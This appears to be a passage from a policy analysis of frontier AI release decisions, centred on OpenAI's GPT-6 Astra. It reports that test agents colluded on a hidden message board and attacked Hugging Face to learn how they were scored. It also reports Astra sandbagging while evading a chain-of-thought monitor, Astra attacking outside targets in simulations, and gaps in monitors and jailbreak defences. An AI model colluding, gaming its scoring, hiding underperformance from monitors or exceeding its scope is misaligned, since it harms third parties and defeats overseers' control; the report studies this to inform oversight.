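A ban may not keep an attacker out for long. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the chikungunya platform and worked with partners to take down its relay networks, the operator regained access within days. Withdrawing a capability from all users is harder to get around, since new accounts don't help, but attackers still keep whatever they have already made.

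In the Yemen case, the weapons group had already built simulation software that runs without Claude. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build the country's intelligence service a surveillance platform that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban disrupted the consultant's further work but not the surveillance.

Capabilities can spread in the same way. Since February, Anthropic has disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese labs to train their own models on Claude's answers. Its research suggests that copying general reasoning ability can also improve a model's biological and cyber abilities. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. If such a lab publishes its model's weights, withdrawing Claude won't take the ability away from anyone who downloads them.

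Withdrawal achieves less when more of the harm would continue without the model. Suppose q turns out to be 0.3, so that general release causes 30 units of harm a year and brings 10 of benefit. If attackers have saved nothing, full withdrawal improves the outcome by 20 units a year. If 80% of the harm would continue anyway, withdrawal prevents only 6 units of harm and gives up 10 of benefit, a net loss of 4. The developer might then do better to keep the model available to defenders, tell software makers which flaws attackers are likely to know about, and help them release patches. It can still justify withdrawing the capability from the public if new attackers would otherwise keep learning from it.

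## A decision followed from start to finish: GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, less than a month after announcing that the model might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI published a statement at each step and a long system card at the end, so outsiders can follow this decision more closely than most. This account begins in July with an accident that didn't involve Astra.

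### The Hugging Face incident and the pause

OpenAI was testing other models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which an AI agent must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Some of the agents instead attacked a real company, Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), two OpenAI employees later told a security conference that the agents had created the board themselves and left information there about vulnerabilities.

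OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks while it better isolated its training systems and expanded monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted a large one on August 28.

OpenAI also believes, based on tests it ran afterwards, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, the incident is weak evidence about misuse by customers. It is stronger evidence about how quickly developers notice problems, because OpenAI took a week to find out what its own agents had done. A developer that promises to notice a working jailbreak within days relies on the same kind of vigilance, though different staff may monitor customers' traffic.

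### Acting on a doubt in August

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical capability, a conclusion it had reached the night before. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, restricted the model's network access, strengthened protection of its weights, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

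The precautionary default worked as intended here. The evidence was incomplete, the possible harm was severe, and a few weeks' delay could not plausibly have caused a comparable disaster. But the default covered only the doubt about capability, as it had with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI said it had scaled up testing of its safeguards but did not say publicly what result would be good enough.

Meanwhile, OpenAI gave defenders more help through Daybreak, its trusted access program for security work. Moon (2026) reported on August 11, in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, that the program now had two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives vetted defenders the ordinary models with fewer refusals. Daybreak Red gives partners a specially trained model, which was then GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios reported that in testing, this model answered 95% of requests for advanced security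 work, compared with 2% for the Blue version of GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.5% for the public version.

OpenAI's *expanding daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* illustrates the difference with a request for a tool that bypasses a built-in protection on Apple computers. GPT-5.6-Cyber helped, but the Blue and public versions of GPT-5.6 Sol refused.

### The finding and the release

By September 1, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into attacks, against 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI distrusts that score because Astra may have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then exploited a different one from memory. It succeeded 31.5% of the time on a set of flaws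 that became public after its training data ended.

The most telling evidence came from a laboratory exercise in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra took 29 hours to break into a browser. The experts then realized that the browser build lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the official release. Astra also took full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

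Outside testers also saw a large improvement, but a less alarming one. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that the model solved 39% of the hard challenges in a test on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the elite challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, so the company could have argued that two laboratory successes weren't enough, but it chose the more cautious reading.

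In the September 1 statement, OpenAI also announced its decision on safeguards, saying it believed they "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. But according to the same statement, a new wave of red-teaming was still in progress, and the release came two days later. OpenAI may have finished that work in time, but it announced its decision before it had all the evidence. After that, anyone at the company who found a serious problem would have had to argue for reversing a public decision.

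OpenAI released Astra to the public with its advanced cyber functions blocked. A small group of testers got those functions first, with Daybreak Blue to follow. This is a sensible combination of options, but it gave defenders little head start, because most of them got the restricted version at about the same time as the public. By contrast, defenders had Anthropic's Mythos Preview for two months before the public got a comparable model.

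Daybreak Blue raised Astra's completion of authorized attack exercises from 7.4% to 76.9%, but Astra still completed only 3.5% of the requests on the test where GPT-5.6-Cyber had answered 95%. Someone who took over a Blue account would therefore get working demonstrations of flaws but little of the most advanced help. OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before they can use Blue.

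### Tests with the safeguards on and off

OpenAI's headline result was that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran those tests on the model alone, without the product's classifiers and monitors.

| Test | Safeguards in place | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of cyber jailbreaks | The model's own refusals | Astra refused 91.5%, GPT-5.6 Sol 59% |
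| Fixed set of jailbreaks for severe biology requests | The model's own refusals | Astra refused 98.2%, GPT-5.6 Sol 10.3% |
| SecureBio's harmful biology requests | A safeguarded version | Astra refused 82.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol 66.2% |
| Known cyber jailbreaks and variations on them | Model and safeguards together | No working exploits on ExploitBench |
| OpenAI's search for new jailbreaks | Model and safeguards together | Some gave help with exploits, and OpenAI then added mitigations |
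| Jailbreak testing by four private firms | Safeguards on, with feedback about what they blocked | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |

The comparison in the first row overstates Astra's improvement. OpenAI had automated attackers write the prompts to defeat earlier models, so GPT-5.6 Sol was bound to do badly. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra, which is a good precaution, and the improvement is too large to be an artifact. But the 91.5% score is on a fixed set of prompts, so it doesn't predict how Astra would do against attackers who retry and adapt.

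OpenAI also ran a more useful test, in which attackers could respond to Astra's answers and the model passed only if it resisted every attempt in a series. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models on this test too.

The tests of the whole system bear most directly on release. One part of OpenAI's automated red-teaming used about 200,000 hours of GPU time, not counting the attackers' own computing. OpenAI reported over 700,000 hours for GPT-5.6, but the two counts may cover different work, and the company says its attackers have become more efficient. The red-teamers could read Astra's reasoning and the safeguard policies, which customers can't. They found new jailbreaks, but OpenAI doesn't say how many, how long each took to find, or how well the fixes held up when attackers varied the technique.

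The four private firms found no qualifying jailbreaks. To qualify, a jailbreak had to make the model give forbidden help, and OpenAI rated its severity by how much of the model's ability survived. This standard is reasonable because an incompetent model is little use to an attacker. But OpenAI didn't publish how many testers took part or how many hours they worked, so outsiders can't tell how much the result rules out.

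The biggest gap in the public evidence is that OpenAI's system card for Astra reports no attempt by AISI to break the misuse safeguards. AISI had the best record of any team against the previous model, GPT-5.6, whose safeguards it broke in every round. The card does include AISI's work on whether Astra stays within its instructions and whether monitors can follow its reasoning. There may be an ordinary explanation for the gap, such as a lack of time. In August, OpenAI had promised that government agencies would test the model's capabilities, but didn't mention its safeguards.

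### Weaknesses that OpenAI disclosed

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's monitors partly rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Astra can control what it writes there much better than its predecessor could. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide this, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the cases, while the same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

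This affects the release decision more through the biology rating than through the cybersecurity rating. OpenAI had already rated Astra at the top cyber level, so hidden cyber ability wouldn't have changed that rating. In biology, OpenAI rated Astra High rather than Critical because the model fell short on all four tests for Critical. A model that deliberately underperformed could produce the same result. The experiments show that Astra can underperform deliberately when instructed, but they don't show that it does so on its own.

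AISI also found that, in simulated hacking exercises that didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into software that other people use. When the rules forbade internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the environment was fake, so nobody knows how often it would do this in a real one.

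OpenAI responded to such risks with a monitor that can stop the model when it exceeds its instructions. The monitor runs alongside the model instead of approving each step, so some harm can occur before the monitor acts. It doesn't cover one of the interfaces that developers use to build products on Astra. For some requests through another interface, it can raise an alert but can't pause the conversation.

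### What supports "sufficiently minimize"

The formal basis for the sentence is Astra's internal Safeguards Report, which informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision. The system card contains a public summary of the report that leaves out some material, including information attackers could use.

The summary supports a weaker claim quite well. Astra's safeguards are probably harder to break than GPT-5.6's, and people who tried to break them for an unknown length of time found no serious way through that OpenAI left unaddressed. To justify "sufficiently", OpenAI also needs to assess the attackers and the damage they could do. It says it considered three disasters: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions. For each, it assessed whether Astra would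 save an attacker skill, time or money. It published no estimate of the remaining risk, so a reader can't tell whether "sufficiently" means a yearly chance of one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

Having better safeguards than the last model isn't enough either, because the capability grew as well. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 real-world challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. If the potential harm rose in the same proportion (it may have risen more or less), Astra's safeguards would have to let through a share of it about 60% smaller than Sol's did to keep the remaining harm at the old level.

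Outsiders also can't check whether anyone on the advisory group disagreed, how quickly OpenAI's staff catch simulated attackers, or what finding would have stopped the launch. OpenAI has a good reason to keep working jailbreaks secret, but publishing the testers' hours, the number of new jailbreaks and the pass mark wouldn't help an attacker much.

### The critics and OpenAI's answers

Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called on OpenAI to reconsider the release. Others want people outside the companies to have a say in such decisions. In November, Amodei, who runs a competitor, proposed putting outside evaluators inside all frontier developers, including his own company, and letting the government block risky training. California sued OpenAI over the earlier accident, the attack on Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026) reports that the state considers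 the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

OpenAI has answered some of this in its statements. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release, told the public about the doubt within a day, kept the most dangerous functions from most users, and has a team on call around the clock to deal with new jailbreaks. It also warned customers that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. It argues that defenders need these abilities before attackers get them.

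These precautions are real, and some of them took OpenAI time and money. But they don't meet the demand for independent oversight, because OpenAI still set the standard, chose the testers and judged the result. It could have let an outside group read the Safeguards Report in confidence and publish a verdict, as METR did with Anthropic's internal risk report. The secrets would have stayed protected, and the public would have learned whether someone with no stake in the launch found the argument convincing.

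### Why GPT-6.1 Astra was different

OpenAI cancelled the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on September 28 after measuring that it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra and less reliable at staying within its authorized scope. However, OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra without having measured how well its safeguards would hold against real attackers, which was the central question about that model.

This case may suggest that measurable faults stop releases and unmeasured ones don't, and there is a plausible reason. People who want to stop a launch can point to a drop in a score without having to argue about how bad the problem might be. Astra's results had made such a drop easy to see. For example, Astra never tried to get around a reviewer that had blocked its action, so a successor that did would stand out. No score measures an unknown weakness in the safeguards, so anyone worried about one has to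 argue that it may exist even though nobody has found it.

Astra's history doesn't fit this neatly, though. OpenAI restricted work on it in August because of a possible fault that it had not measured but could not rule out, and released it despite faults it had measured, including the decline in monitorability. On the day OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, AISI reported that Astra attacked outside software in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models had. That is also a failure to stay within scope, but Astra stayed on the market.

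The two decisions also differed in how much OpenAI stood to lose. When it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and a day later it launched a line of always-on agents built on that model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also introduced GPT-6.1 Terra, a sibling of the cancelled model, on October 26. Holding back GPT-6 Astra would have left OpenAI with no new flagship. Companies may find it easier to cancel a small upgrade than a flagship.

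Two cases are too few to tell which of these explanations is right. Suppose measured faults stop 70% of releases and unmeasured ones stop 30%. The chance that the measured fault stops its release and the unmeasured one doesn't, as happened here, is then 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. If both kinds of fault stop half of all releases, the chance is 25%. Somebody who began undecided between these two hypotheses should end up about 66% confident in the first. Both cases also come from one company, and the public doesn't hear about every model a company drops. Anthropic's postponement in November is evidence against the first hypothesis, because the company postponed when its misuse classifiers weren't ready.

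The pair does show that OpenAI can cancel a flagship model when a result looks bad enough. A committee worried about unmeasured faults could therefore find ways to measure some of them before launch. For example, it could require staff to catch eight of ten simulated attackers, so that a failure would be easy to see.

### What has happened since

On November 5, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for security research (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*). OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set. Only authorized security researchers can use it (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils GPT-6 Cyber*). Vetted defenders therefore got the strongest tools nine weeks after the public got the restricted model. Training a model to respect limits addresses accidents like the one in July, but it does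 less about a researcher who deliberately sets the wrong limits or a thief using that researcher's account.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17, and GPT-6.2 Astra is now OpenAI's strongest public model. The company's threat analysis for the first Astra covered only biological, chemical and cyber threats, but it now also covers AI that improves AI (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

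Two weeks later, AISI settled most of the remaining doubt about capability. It reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, without help, in every run they completed. The network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, and GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. AISI thinks the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating of both models. However, the conditions favored the attacker, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

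AISI ran the exercise with the safeguards switched off, so it provides no evidence about how well they work. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost for breaking into the network was $168, so for an attacker facing a similar network, nearly all of the expense and difficulty would come from getting past OpenAI's safeguards or into a vetted account.

No public report appears to link a serious attack to Astra in its first three months, but this is only weak evidence that the safeguards have worked, because the period is so short.
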